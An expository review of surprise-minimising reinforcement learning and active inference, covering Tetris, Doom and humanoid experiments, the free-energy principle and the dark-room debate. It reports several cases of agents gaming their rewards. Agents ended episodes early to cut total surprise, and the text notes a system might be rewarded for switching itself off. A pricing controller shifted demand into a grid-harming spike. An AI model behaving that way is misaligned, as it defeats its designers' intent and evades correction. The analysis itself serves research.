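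A policy that can predict its own codes should also cope when its sensors fail. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that running on predictions alone lowers the expected return by at most R_max√(C/2), where R_max is the highest possible return and C is the information budget for an episode. The bound is uninformative once C reaches 2, because it then allows a loss of R_max. In experiments, as more observations were withheld at random, RPC kept more of its reward than the alternatives, including policies with a separately learned predictive model. Compressed policies also coped better with heavier bodies and lower friction. However, a policy restricted to few bits often earns less on the task it was trained for.

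Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated robots, but cautioned that RPC is not designed to minimise the entropy rate. On Ant, a version of PARL had a return of 6,173, compared with 5,640 for the better of two RPC settings, and was more predictable. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best returns were almost the same, at 2,645 and 2,667. Both methods need a task reward. Without one, an RPC agent can avoid all penalties by ignoring its sensors, and PARL does not favour a useful predictable path over a useless one.

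### Expecting what one prefers

The *free-energy principle*, a theory of brain function developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from the observation that an organism survives only while its bodily states stay within certain bounds. States outside those bounds are improbable for an organism of its kind, and so surprising. Models in *active inference*, the account of perception and action built on this principle, express such bounds through the preference prior p̃(o). For a person, this prior might give a body temperature of 37 °C a high probability and 30 °C a very low one.

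Visiting a state repeatedly does not change these probabilities. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) distinguish the entropy of the states an agent visits from its surprise under a model of the kind of creature it is. They use this distinction to answer the dark-room problem, the objection that an agent avoiding surprise should sit in the dark forever. A SMiRL agent that stayed at 30 °C would soon find that temperature familiar, but under a fixed prior that gives 30 °C a probability of 1/64, each further step there would still carry 6 bits of surprise.

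A preference prior plays much the same role as a task reward. Schwartenbeck and colleagues define the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of its prior probability, so specifying one also specifies the other. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) calls the preference prior the key component in determining an agent's behaviour. When an active inference agent does something useful, it is therefore partly because its designer specified the useful outcome.

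### Free energy as a bound on surprise

An agent often cannot calculate the surprise of an observation directly. It would have to add up the probability of that observation under every possible hidden cause, and there may be too many. *Variational free energy* replaces the sum with something the agent can calculate from its current beliefs. If q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state s, and p(o, s) is its model of how states and observations occur together, then

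F(q) = Σ q(s) log₂ [q(s) / p(o, s)] = −log₂ p(o) + D(q(s)‖p(s | o)).

The divergence D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise. F equals the surprise when q is the correct posterior p(s | o), the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the observation.

Suppose an agent senses warm air and must infer whether a heater is on. It initially gave this a probability of 50%, and its model says that the air is warm 90% of the time with the heater on and 20% of the time with it off. The probability of warm air is therefore 0.55, and its surprise is 0.86 bits. If the agent keeps its belief at 50%, its free energy is 1.24 bits. If it raises the belief to the correct 82%, free energy falls to 0.86 bits. Changing the belief cannot lower free energy further, because the remaining 0.86 bits are the surprise of the observation. In active inference, perception lowers free energy by improving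 beliefs, and action lowers it by changing what the agent observes.

### Why information can be worth seeking

Variational free energy concerns an observation that the agent already has. To choose between policies, the agent needs a score for observations it has not yet made, and active inference uses *expected free energy*. Furutanpey and Dustdar write it, for a policy π, as

G(π) = −E[log₂ p̃(o)] − E[D(q(s | o, π)‖q(s | π))] − E[D(q(θ | o, s, π)‖q(θ))],

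where θ stands for the unknown parameters of the environment and E for an average over what the agent predicts will happen. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest G. The *preference term* is the expected surprise under the preference prior. The *state-information term* subtracts the amount that the observation is expected to change beliefs about the present hidden state, and the *parameter-information term* subtracts the expected change in beliefs about how the environment works.

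In the seven-cell grid with the noisy sensor, an agent that has no idea which cell it is in starts with 2.81 bits of uncertainty. One sensor reading gives it 0.72 bits of state information on average, and a reading from a perfect sensor would give it all 2.81.

Parameter information is the expected surprise of the next state minus the part that would remain even if the agent knew θ. For example, suppose an agent can flip either of two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The next flip of either coin has an expected surprise of 1 bit. For the fair coin, all of that surprise would remain even if the agent knew θ, so a flip gives no parameter information. A flip of the other coin reveals which kind it is, so it gives 1 bit of parameter information. An agent with no preference between heads and tails will therefore flip the unknown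 coin.

SMiRL does not reward an agent for what it learns from an observation. If heads and tails have been equally common so far, the first flip of either coin earns −1 bit. A SMiRL agent that plans ahead will also choose the unknown coin, but only because that coin will keep landing with the same face up and that face will become familiar. After one flip there is nothing more to learn about the coin, but the reward for familiarity keeps growing. Berseth and colleagues likewise distinguish methods based on learning progress, which learn the parameters of the environment's dynamics, from SMiRL, which learns to control which states occur.

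Any reward-maximising agent may gather information that will help it earn more later. In expected free energy, information counts even when the agent never uses it, and *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) singles this out as an especially clear difference from standard decision-making under partial observability. Whether the agent gathers it depends on how strong its preferences are. Add to the example a third coin, known to have two heads, and let the preference prior favour heads:

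| Prior probability of heads | G for the two-headed coin (bits) | Preference term for the unknown coin (bits) | G for the unknown coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.74 | 0.74 |

These figures cover a single flip and leave out the state-information term. An agent with a mild preference for heads flips the unknown coin to find out what it is, but one with a strong preference takes the certain heads. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) points out that without any preferences, expected free energy reduces to information gain, so the agent acts only out of curiosity.

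Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that this curiosity does not follow from minimising surprise. Variational free energy can also be written as a penalty for moving beliefs away from the prior, minus a term for how well those beliefs explain the observation. When they extend this formula to future observations in what they consider the natural way, the penalty remains, so an agent that expects to learn a great deal expects a large penalty. Expected free energy is this extended quantity minus the expected information gain. On their account, active inference agents seek information because the theory's developers chose an objective that rewards it, and the general principle of minimising free energy would also have allowed an objective that discourages it.

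The state-information term causes a further difficulty when the agent can observe its state directly. Furutanpey and Dustdar note that the term then equals the entropy of the predicted state, so it would credit an agent for watching a fair coin. They leave it out, as does *Scaling active inference* (2019) in its fully observed experiments. Schwartenbeck and colleagues keep an entropy term, and score a policy by the divergence of its predicted outcomes from the preferred ones:

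D(predicted‖preferred) = −E[log₂ p̃(o)] − H(predicted).

If an agent likes two outcomes equally, always choosing the same one gives a divergence of 1 bit, while choosing each half the time gives 0. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that this may be why people value variety more when buying chocolate bars than when buying cars. Under SMiRL's reward, always choosing the same outcome would be better.

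### Four behaviours compared

To compare the aims, consider an agent whose state consists of its position, the picture on a screen and the temperature. It can do one of four things indefinitely:

- It can sit in one cell of an unheated hall.
- It can walk a fixed loop of eight cells in the hall.
- It can sit in the hall and watch a screen that shows one of eight pictures at random at each step.
- It can sit in a heated room and hold the temperature at a target.

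The hall always has the same temperature, far below the target. In the heated room, when the temperature is on target, a disturbance lowers or raises it by one degree, each with probability 1/4. The agent's correction always brings it back at the next step. The temperature is on target two-thirds of the time, and one degree low or one degree high one-sixth of the time each.

The preference prior covers only the temperature. It assigns probability 1/2 to the target, 1/8 to each reading one degree away, and 1/64 to each of sixteen other readings, including the hall's. In the heated room, the average surprise under this prior is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 1.67 bits. State entropy is calculated over all the agent's states together, because SMiRL's density model pools them.

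| Behaviour | State entropy (bits) | Transition entropy (bits) | Surprise under the preference prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting in one cell | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Walking the loop | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Watching the screen | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Holding the temperature | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

Sitting still has the lowest state entropy, and it ties with the loop for the lowest transition entropy. SMiRL ranks holding the temperature above walking the loop, because the loop spreads the agent's time over eight states. Minimising transition entropy reverses that order, because the agent can never predict the disturbances in the heated room. Only the preference prior ranks the temperature task first, and it ranks the other three activities equally.

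We can use the same numbers to calculate how many fewer bits an RPC agent needs when it predicts. If its code is an exact copy of the temperature, compressing each reading separately takes 1.25 bits per step. Predicting from the previous reading reduces this to 1.00, because the return to the target is certain. For an agent that needs to know its position on the loop, prediction reduces the number of bits from 3 to 0.

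If the heater could hold the temperature exactly on target, the average surprise under the preference prior would fall from 1.67 bits to 1.00. But the divergence used by Schwartenbeck and colleagues would rise from 0.42 bits to 1.00, because the prior also gives some probability to other temperatures, which the agent would never experience. A designer who uses the divergence therefore has to specify both the target and the desired amount of variation.

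Information terms could also change the order of the behaviours. Suppose the agent understands everything except how often each picture appears, and starts with a count of one for each. The first picture then provides 0.52 bits of parameter information on average. The next provides 0.29 bits after every picture has appeared once, and 0.06 bits after each has appeared ten times. These gains are too small to offset the 4.33 bits by which the hall is worse than the heated room. If the preference prior were flat, all four behaviours would have the same preference term and the agent would begin by watching the screen. If the original prior were centred on the hall's temperature instead, the penalty per step would be 1 bit for each activity in the hall and 6 bits for holding the heated room at its old target.

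## Environments in which avoiding surprise produces useful behaviour

In the last comparison, the agent held the right temperature because a designer had specified it in the preference prior. SMiRL has no such prior, so it can produce a useful skill only in environments where that skill keeps the agent in familiar states. Berseth and colleagues expect such skills in *unstable* environments, where varied and disruptive events happen even if the agent does nothing purposeful. In Tetris, for example, new blocks keep arriving, and a player who places them carelessly soon fills the board.

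Avoiding surprise produces useful behaviour only if disorder grows while the agent is passive and the agent can limit it. An agent that does nothing in a still, empty room already has the lowest possible state entropy, and no policy lowers the entropy much in a storm with nothing to build a shelter from, so neither agent has anything to learn. The orderly states must also be ones that the designer would count as success, since a robot lying flat on the ground can be as steady as one that stands.

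The main experiments date from 2019 to 2021, and all of them ran in simulation.

### A score for instability

To check whether a game is unstable, Berseth and colleagues compare the state entropy of three agents. One trains with SMiRL, one acts at random, and one trains with Random Network Distillation (RND), which rewards unfamiliar observations. The score adds two differences:

score = (H_SMiRL − H_random) + (H_RND − H_random).

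The first difference is normally negative and the second positive. Suppose, hypothetically, that SMiRL reaches an entropy of 4 bits and RND reaches 10. If random play gives 9 bits, the score is −5 + 1 = −4, because acting at random already produces most of the available disorder. If random play gives 5 bits, the score is −1 + 5 = +4, because an agent has to seek disorder to reach most of it.

| Game | Score |
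|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −43.4 |
| Tetris | −10.4 |
| TakeCover (Doom) | −8.5 |
| Carnival (Atari) | −2.7 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | +4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | +14.3 |

The printed sums are correct, but some entries disagree with the raw entropies in the paper's appendix. For TakeCover, the main table gives the difference between RND and random play as −1.2, but the raw entropies give +1.2, which would change the score from −8.5 to −6.1. An entry for River Raid, another Atari game, comes out at 1.1 instead of 0.3. The appendix also lists the relative entropies of its first three games in the wrong order. Correcting these discrepancies would not reclassify any unstable game as stable.

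The score has three weaknesses. A score near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions, as in Carnival, where the two differences are 20.4 and −23.1. Scores from different games are not comparable in size, because a state with more components has more entropy to gain or lose. The formula also includes SMiRL's own result, so a strongly negative score partly reflects SMiRL's success in finding order and cannot independently predict it.

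Another problem is that random play itself adds disorder. In the seven-cell grid with a single agent and no slips, an agent that picks among its five actions at random spends equal time in every cell in the long run, which gives the maximum state entropy of 2.81 bits. RND cannot exceed that, and a SMiRL agent can stand still and reach 0. The score is then −2.81, which would class the grid as unstable although only the agent moves. Comparing SMiRL with an agent that does nothing would avoid the mistake, since that agent's entropy is also 0.

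### Tetris and Doom

For the video games, Berseth and colleagues trained SMiRL with deep Q-learning and compared it with two novelty-seeking methods, RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), and with an "oracle" trained directly on the task reward. After 3,000 epochs, or rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played Tetris almost perfectly, matching the oracle and not losing. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) had reported the same outcome after 2,000 epochs in an earlier version of the experiment. The novelty seekers kept building new patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse as training went on.

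A rough calculation shows why familiar boards and good play coincide. SMiRL adds up the surprise of each cell separately. On a board four cells wide and ten high, a good player keeps the upper eight rows empty, and once the model has learned this, those rows add almost no surprise. If each of the eight cells in the bottom two rows is full half the time, the total is about 8 bits per step. A careless player lets the board fill steadily until it resets. The lowest cells are then nearly always full and the highest nearly always empty, but cells in the middle are full about half the time, and the total is about 29 bits per step.

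*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which Berseth co-wrote, repeated the Tetris experiment with deep Q-learning and five random seeds (separate training runs). Surprise-minimising agents consistently survived to the limit of 200 steps. The surprise reward was a better learning signal than the task reward, which was −100 for a losing step and 0 otherwise, and so gave the agent little guidance until it lost. This is good evidence that the result is repeatable, but it is not an independent replication, because the team used the original Tetris code.

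The two Doom tasks put the agent in a room with enemies. In TakeCover, the enemies throw fireballs, which the agent can only dodge. In DefendTheLine, some enemies also advance, and the agent can shoot them. SMiRL learned to dodge the fireballs, while the novelty-seeking agents did worse over time. An exploding fireball fills the agent's view with unusual pixel values, so avoiding damage also keeps the image familiar.

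The 2024 team built a new game on the same principle. In Butterflies, the agent moves around a map where butterflies fly at random, and the task reward is +1 for each one it catches. A caught butterfly no longer produces new configurations, so catching them lowers state entropy. On a 32 × 32 map, a random agent caught few butterflies, while the surprise minimiser learned to hunt them. On a 10 × 10 map, random movement was enough to catch most of them, so a high score there is poor evidence of skill.

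### A humanoid on a cliff and a pedestal

In the Cliff task, the simulated humanoid starts at the edge, already moving forward. In the Pedestal task, it stands on a narrow platform while random forces push its limbs and boxes fly at it. Berseth and colleagues trained these agents with trust region policy optimisation and counted their falls.

SMiRL reduced falls in both tasks. On the cliff, the robot learned to brace itself against the ground and steady itself at the edge. On the pedestal, it learned to respond to the disturbances and stay on top. The novelty-seeking agents tended to jump off, because a tumbling body passes through many different poses.

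The state here contains joint rotations and limb speeds, so a fall produces a burst of unusual values. A robot that stays up keeps those values within a narrow range, whether it stands upright or crouches, and the number of falls does not distinguish between these postures. These results are evidence that SMiRL can learn active balance, which is a hard control problem, but they do not show that it would favour a posture from which the robot could do anything else.

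### How much the choice of tasks contributes

Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable, but had to change the rules of some. In their first attempts, agents reduced their total surprise by ending episodes early. With the figures above, 200 steps of good Tetris add up to about 1,600 bits of surprise, while a game lost after 13 steps at 29 bits each adds up to only 377. The researchers therefore let the Tetris board reset in mid-episode and ran Doom in "god mode", in which the player cannot die.

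The agents learned to survive under rules that made losing lead to more surprising states. Under the ordinary rules, losing ends surprise, so the same reward can favour losing. A robot or program that can switch itself off may likewise be rewarded for doing so, unless its designer finds some equivalent of god mode.

With continuous states, the reward can instead favour longer episodes. A probability density can exceed 1, which makes its logarithm positive, so a steady robot may earn a positive reward at every step. If a fall ended the episode, the robot would have a reason to stay up just to keep collecting reward. Berseth and colleagues also ran the humanoid tasks with fixed-length episodes, which removes the incentives to shorten or prolong an episode.

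The 2024 team also used MinAtar, a suite of five simplified Atari games, which is a fairer test because nobody selected the games for their disorder. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, an agent trained on the task reward had about the same state entropy as a random one. The amount of surprise in those games therefore can't distinguish good play from random play, and a reward for seeking or avoiding it gives little guidance. In the other two games, Freeway and Breakout, an agent that could choose between seeking and avoiding surprise scored close to the one trained on the task reward. In the original Atari version of Freeway, where the state is an image, the agent that only avoided surprise scored zero.

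The successful tasks also let the agent see most of the disorder it was supposed to control. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested an agent that sees only a small area around itself. The environment has an empty room and a busy room in which two particles move around, and the agent can stop a particle by tagging it. An agent trained with SMiRL on the raw observations often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. The paper's own method rewards the agent for keeping its beliefs about the whole environment stable, including the parts out of view. Under that reward, the agent looked for the particles and stopped them.

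Whether avoiding surprise produces useful behaviour depends on what counts as the state. If an agent's model covers only what its camera shows, the agent can lower surprise as effectively by turning away from a disturbance as by ending it. In Tetris, the agent can't turn away because the whole board is always in view.

### Adding surprise to a task reward

A designer can add the SMiRL reward, weighted by α, to an existing task reward. Berseth and colleagues tested this combination on DefendTheLine and on Walk, in which the humanoid learns to walk. In Walk, the added term sped up learning and reduced the number of falls during training. Starting the density model with data from earlier walking improved both results further. That data is a form of supervision, so this last result shows how well SMiRL can use examples of the desired behaviour rather than what it discovers without them.

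*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* applies the same sum to electricity pricing. Each day in its simulation, a controller receives the grid's prices, sets prices for office workers, and observes how they shift their consumption in response. The task reward depends on the total energy cost. The controller learns with PPO, with or without the SMiRL term.

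With the SMiRL weight α at about 0.12, the controller reached its best energy reward after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 for PPO alone. Both ended at the same level. Consumption also varied less from day to day with the SMiRL term. A weight of 0.01 made no clear difference, while weights of 0.25 and above led to a worse final result than PPO alone, perhaps because the controller explored too little.

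Small changes in the weight α matter because the SMiRL reward includes the logarithm of the day-to-day spread at every hour, whereas the energy reward is based on a single logarithm, that of the cost. If the state has 24 hourly readings, halving the spread at every hour adds 24α times as much reward as halving the energy bill. This factor is 0.24 at α = 0.01, 2.88 at 0.12 and 6 at 0.25. Taking readings every quarter of an hour would make it four times as large at the same α, so a weight that suits one installation may be wrong for another that records more data.

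The speed-up is also less certain than the curves make it look. The shaded bands show how much observations varied within bins of 100 steps, not how much results varied between repeated training runs. A gain of this size in one run could be partly due to luck, especially after a search for the best weight. The study was preparation for an experiment with real office workers, whose habits may be less regular than those of the simulated workers.

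*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared mice with reinforcement learning agents in an arena where a robot hunts the mouse and stops it with a puff of air. Mice often wait near the entrance before setting out, and in 27.7% of runs they barely moved during the first six steps. A standard agent trained on +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff never waited. Han and colleagues added a surprise penalty, hoping to make the agent cautious, but its routes hardly changed and it still did not wait. When they combined the penalty with a training method that replays and exaggerates bad encounters, the penalty seemed to cancel some of that method's benefit.

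The researchers think the surprise penalty worked less well because it applies to every surprising change, including an escape from danger to safety. They had more success with a penalty that rises when the estimated values of the available actions differ widely, as they do when the predator is close. With this second penalty and the replay method, the agent waited in about 32.4% of runs.

This was only a loose test of SMiRL, because Han and colleagues replaced the density model of visited states with the error of a model that predicts the next state's latent code. Using this error comes closer to penalising unpredictable changes than unfamiliar states. Their printed formula also has the opposite sign from the one they describe, so as written it would reward unlikely states. The result suggests that a general penalty on surprise need not make an agent cautious, but only if the program used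 the sign described in the text. If it used the sign in the formula, the result is not evidence about the effect of avoiding surprise.

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) penalises complexity in the agent's actions rather than its states. It subtracts from the task reward a multiple of H(a_{1:T−1} | z_{1:T}), the entropy of the agent's sequence of actions given its sequence of state representations. A robot that crosses unfamiliar ground with simple, regular movements can do well under this penalty, whereas SMiRL would penalise it if the unfamiliar ground were part of its state.

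### Starting from examples

Using earlier walking data is one case of a more general technique, in which the designer fills the history with examples before an episode begins. The density model then assigns those examples high probability from the first step, so the agent is rewarded for reaching similar states. The examples don't need to include the actions that led to them. Berseth and colleagues demonstrated this in Tetris by supplying pictures of a desired board, one with a box pattern and one with a checkerboard. The agent placed its blocks to approximate the picture.

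In the shelter example, an agent using the counting model received −3.91 bits when it first entered the shelter after ten steps outdoors. Suppose instead that its history starts with 20 pictures of the interior. The model then assigns the inside view a probability of 21/25 before the agent has seen it, so entering gives a reward of −0.25 bits. Each kind of weather has a probability of 1/25 and gives −4.64 bits. The agent therefore has a reason to go in immediately, even if it does not plan ahead.

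Pre-filled examples resemble a preference prior, but they lose influence as the agent adds its own experience. If the agent is shut out for 100 steps and sees each of the four kinds of weather 25 times, another outdoor view has a surprise of 2.27 bits and the interior has a surprise of 2.57 bits, so the agent's experience now outweighs the examples. A designer can delay this by supplying more copies of the examples, or prevent it by never updating the model, which makes the examples a fixed prior.

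The method also imitates the states in a demonstration but not their order, because order has no effect on the density model. A demonstration of making tea would produce the same model if the designer played it backwards. This does no harm when the goal is a pattern on a board or a steady gait, but it makes the method poorly suited to tasks whose steps must happen in sequence.

### Behaviour the designer never intended

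Berseth and colleagues suggest that the combined reward might also discourage unintended solutions. Designers often write task rewards that an agent can satisfy in ways they did not foresee. A term that favours familiar states might discourage these solutions because they tend to be strange. The paper leaves this idea to future work and does not test it.

In the electricity study, the controller cut consumption during peak-price hours by shifting it to the hours just before. This lowered the building's costs, but the resulting spike in demand would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. The SMiRL term made this pattern more consistent from day to day and did not prevent the spike. The study attributes the problem to the task reward, which did not account for the effect on the grid, and proposes changing it so that the controller spreads consumption over the off-peak hours.

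A density model fitted to the agent's own history would have done little better. An unintended strategy is surprising when the agent first tries it, but it becomes the most familiar thing in the model if the agent repeats it every day. The surprise-minimising term can then make the strategy harder to abandon, because returning to normal consumption would be unfamiliar. A history pre-filled with acceptable behaviour would discourage the strategy from the start, as long as the designer has examples of such behaviour and the agent's own experience does not outweigh them.

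## Why agents that avoid surprise settle into inactivity

In Tetris, an agent has to act because blocks keep arriving whatever it does. In an environment where nothing arrives, an agent rewarded for familiar states gets the highest reward by staying where it is. Critics of surprise-based theories of the brain raised this issue, known as the dark-room problem, years before SMiRL.

### The dark-room argument

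The original target is *predictive processing*, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the errors in those predictions. Ambitious versions extend this to movement, so that a person reaches for a glass because the brain predicts the reach and the muscles make the prediction true. *The Problems with Prediction*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

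1. Everything an agent does serves to minimise its surprise.
2. Such an agent would do best in a place free of unexpected stimuli, and the surest way to avoid unexpected stimuli is to have none at all.
3. An animal that stayed in such a place would find neither food nor a mate, and its kind would die out.
4. Animals do not behave like this, so something other than surprise minimisation must drive at least some of their actions.

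The paper separates several complaints that are often confused. One is that the theory predicts that agents will avoid stimuli. Another is that it cannot explain play and exploration, even if it predicts that agents will stay out of the dark. A third is the worry that any repair will make the theory compatible with every possible behaviour.

The argument refutes a theory of animals because its conclusion is something animals do not do. But a designer can build an artificial agent for which the first step is true by construction, and which needs neither food nor offspring. If the second step also holds, the conclusion is a prediction of what the agent will do.

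### Replies from prior expectations

Most defenders reject the second step. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, present the dispute as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston answers that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its sensations. Schwartenbeck and colleagues also rely on this distinction. A dark room contains little variety, but an animal built to expect light and food would still find it surprising and leave. An animal with other expectations would stay, and Friston gives the example of species that evolved to live in caves.

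Thornton objects that everything now depends on where the probabilities come from. If they are the frequencies of raw sensory data, the agent should head for the nearest dark room. If the agent may interpret the data in any way, almost any behaviour counts as reducing surprise. He imagines four camera robots in a football stadium, each minimising surprise under a different model, that all see the same pink blob in one corner of the image. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob's edge. Another, under whose model images made of blobs are the most likely, does nothing. A third, under whose model smooth patches of colour are improbable, wanders until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth identifies the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

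Friston accepts that the possible models are endless, but holds that evolution or a designer would keep the one with the lowest average free energy. Clark doubts this, because someone must first specify the robots' job and the period over which to average. Thornton's example supports Clark. When the blob appears, the idle robot has very little surprise, so a designer who selected for low surprise alone might keep a camera that never moves. Selecting for good football footage would avoid this, but that criterion is a task reward.

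### Sun and Firestone's objection

Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) begins by questioning two simpler replies. Hunger would not drive a pure surprise minimiser out of the room, because steadily growing hunger is easy to predict, all the way to death. Exploration might improve later predictions, but people also dance, ride rollercoasters and read poetry, and it is far from clear that all of these activities do.

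Sun and Firestone concede that Friston's reply explains why an agent would leave a dark room. If people predict that they will not linger in dark rooms, staying produces an error and leaving removes it. But they object that a theorist can supply such a prediction for any behaviour. A theorist could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which the linguist Noam Chomsky had dismissed as either false or empty.

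They also ask why a prediction error should lead to action at all. A thirsty person who predicts drinking can remove the error by drinking or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it may be easier. The theory could include some predictions that evidence can't change, but hunger strikers and people observing a religious fast seem to revise exactly these predictions.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer in *Controlled Optimism* that some predictions are optimistic. The body keeps expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine, and the persistent prediction error drives the search for food. A prediction acts as a goal when its *precision*, the confidence attached to it, is high enough for it to withstand contrary evidence and lead to action. Less precise predictions are revised to fit the evidence. In a hunger striker, a political commitment temporarily has higher precision than the expectation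 of food.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond by equipping the dark room with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. An agent whose optimistic predictions concern only its bodily state should stay there for good, yet it seems unlikely that a person would. Predictions about seeing friends and going on hikes would get the agent out, but they are optimistic only because the agent wants those things, and the theory was supposed to explain behaviour without appealing to wants. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may take less cash to prevent it, but if predicting a meal makes an agent eat, predicting a binge should make it drink.

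Precision might solve this problem by distinguishing a gloomy forecast, held as a belief, from a wish, held as a goal. But unless the theory specifies in advance which predictions will be precise, precision just replaces desire in the explanation.

In their letter *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue instead that an agent that minimises surprise over a long period has to learn about its world, even if this raises surprise for a while. Expected free energy includes a reward for information gain, which they say arises naturally from the mathematics. Three of the letter's four authors had argued otherwise in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that same year. Sun and Firestone add that Seth and colleagues never say how long that period is.

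The information term keeps an agent exploring only while it has something left to learn. On the eight-picture screen described earlier, for example, the expected information from each new picture soon fell close to zero. An agent driven by curiosity alone would leave the dark room, learn what it could and then have no further reason to stay outside.

*The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) uses a simulated agent and attributes the paradox mainly to a different assumption, the long-standing belief that agents need accurate models of the world. This fits the replies that appeal to priors, because an optimistic prediction is useful only while it is inaccurate. A starving animal that accurately predicted its own low glucose would have no error to correct.

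### A reward with no preferences

The replies that appeal to priors all give the agent expectations that its experience does not overwrite. SMiRL has none, because its density model is fitted to whatever the agent has encountered in the episode. If the agent sits in the dark, the model comes to predict darkness. This is the kind of model that Baltieri and Buckley blame, one meant to be accurate. Furutanpey and Dustdar note that Friston's reply depends on priors that belong to a type of organism, and that a preference-free reward has no such priors.

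*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same distinction within active inference. An agent without preferences has minimised its free energy once its beliefs fit its surroundings, but an agent with preferences must also obtain the observations it prefers. The paper says this requirement solves the dark-room problem.

A designer can give a SMiRL agent preferences by filling its history with examples, but those preferences last only if the designer stops updating the model. In that case, the designer has still specified the desired outcome.

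A SMiRL agent may stay idle because doing nothing earns the highest reward, or because training has failed to find a better policy. In the first case, better training only makes the agent idle more reliably, whereas in the second, more exploration can help. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so working out the rewards before trying to fix it helps show which fix is needed.

### Still worlds

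In a static environment, inactivity is optimal for an agent that minimises surprise. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that SMiRL may trivially find low-entropy policies in such environments. Furutanpey and Dustdar make the same point about a static maze, where any policy that stays put is as good as any other, wherever the exit is. The maze was later used to test methods that can switch between seeking and avoiding surprise.

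The counting model from the shelter example can be used to calculate the size of this effect. Suppose only the agent moves in a grid of 100 cells, and the model gives each cell the probability (count + 1)/(t + 100). Over 100 observations, an agent that never moves has a total surprise of 194.9 bits, nearly all of it because the model starts by treating every cell as equally likely. An agent that walks to a cell eighteen moves away and stays there has a total of 312.1 bits. To get the agent to make that trip, the designer would need to add a task reward worth at least 117 bits to offset the extra surprise.

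An agent can also withdraw and still act usefully. In Assault, an Atari shooting game, the SMiRL agent hid on the left of the screen but was good at shooting the ships. The disorder in that game comes from outside the agent, so shooting the ships presumably reduced it.

### Early habits

The state an agent stays in can depend on where it starts. Suppose there are two perfectly steady states, A and B, and the model assigns each the probability (count + 1)/(t + 2), where count is the number of steps spent in that state and t is the total number of steps so far. After 20 steps in A, another step there has probability 21/22 and gives a reward of −0.07 bits. A first visit to B has probability 1/22 and gives a reward of −4.46 bits.

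In the shelter example, steadier conditions indoors eventually offset the added surprise of moving, but here nothing offsets it. Over the next 20 steps, staying in A adds 0.97 bits of surprise and moving to B adds 37.97, and the gap widens with every further step. If the agent had started in B, the same figures would apply with A and B swapped, and it would stay there. If the useful work is in B, an agent that starts in A settles on an optimum in which it does none of that work.

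The habit also gets stronger the longer the agent stays in A. The first step into B produces 6 bits of surprise after 62 steps in A and 10 bits after 1,022. A fixed preference for B would instead give the agent the same reason to leave A at every step.

Suppose B really is calmer, with only one view while A alternates between two, and the agent estimates each view's probability as (count + 1)/(t + 3). If the agent moves to B after 20 steps in A, its total surprise falls below what it would have been in A only on its 65th step in B. After 100 steps in A, this takes about 335 steps. In a 500-step episode, the move is therefore worth making only during roughly the first 115 steps. An agent that stays in A at step 20 misses a better policy, but staying at step 200 is right because too little of the episode remains.

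This kind of lock-in ends with the episode, when SMiRL discards the density model. The policy carries over and can learn to move to B at the start of an episode, but only if the agent stayed in B long enough in an earlier episode for the benefit to appear.

### Calmer places that training does not find

Berseth and colleagues built an environment, HauntedHouse, in which the agent cannot easily reach a place where little changes. The agent starts on the left of a map, pursued by enemies. The right side has a safe room that the enemies cannot enter, but the doors on the way there change position in every episode. The agent therefore has to search for the doors, which brings unfamiliar views, before it can reach the safe room.

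SMiRL alone did not explore well enough to reach the safe room. When the researchers added a bonus based on how often the agent had visited each location, it learned to look for the doors and escape. Its surprise was higher early in the episode but much lower later. Escaping was therefore a better policy under the SMiRL reward, but the agent did not find it without the bonus.

In the Treadmill task, a simulated humanoid stands on a small platform that moves backwards at 1 metre per second. SMiRL alone learned to jump forward, which kept the robot on the platform for longer, but did not learn a good walking gait. Adding a novelty bonus improved the gait and kept the robot on longer still. An agent trained only to seek novelty rolled around on the treadmill. On the Cliff and Pedestal tasks, where SMiRL already found good policies, the bonus did not help.

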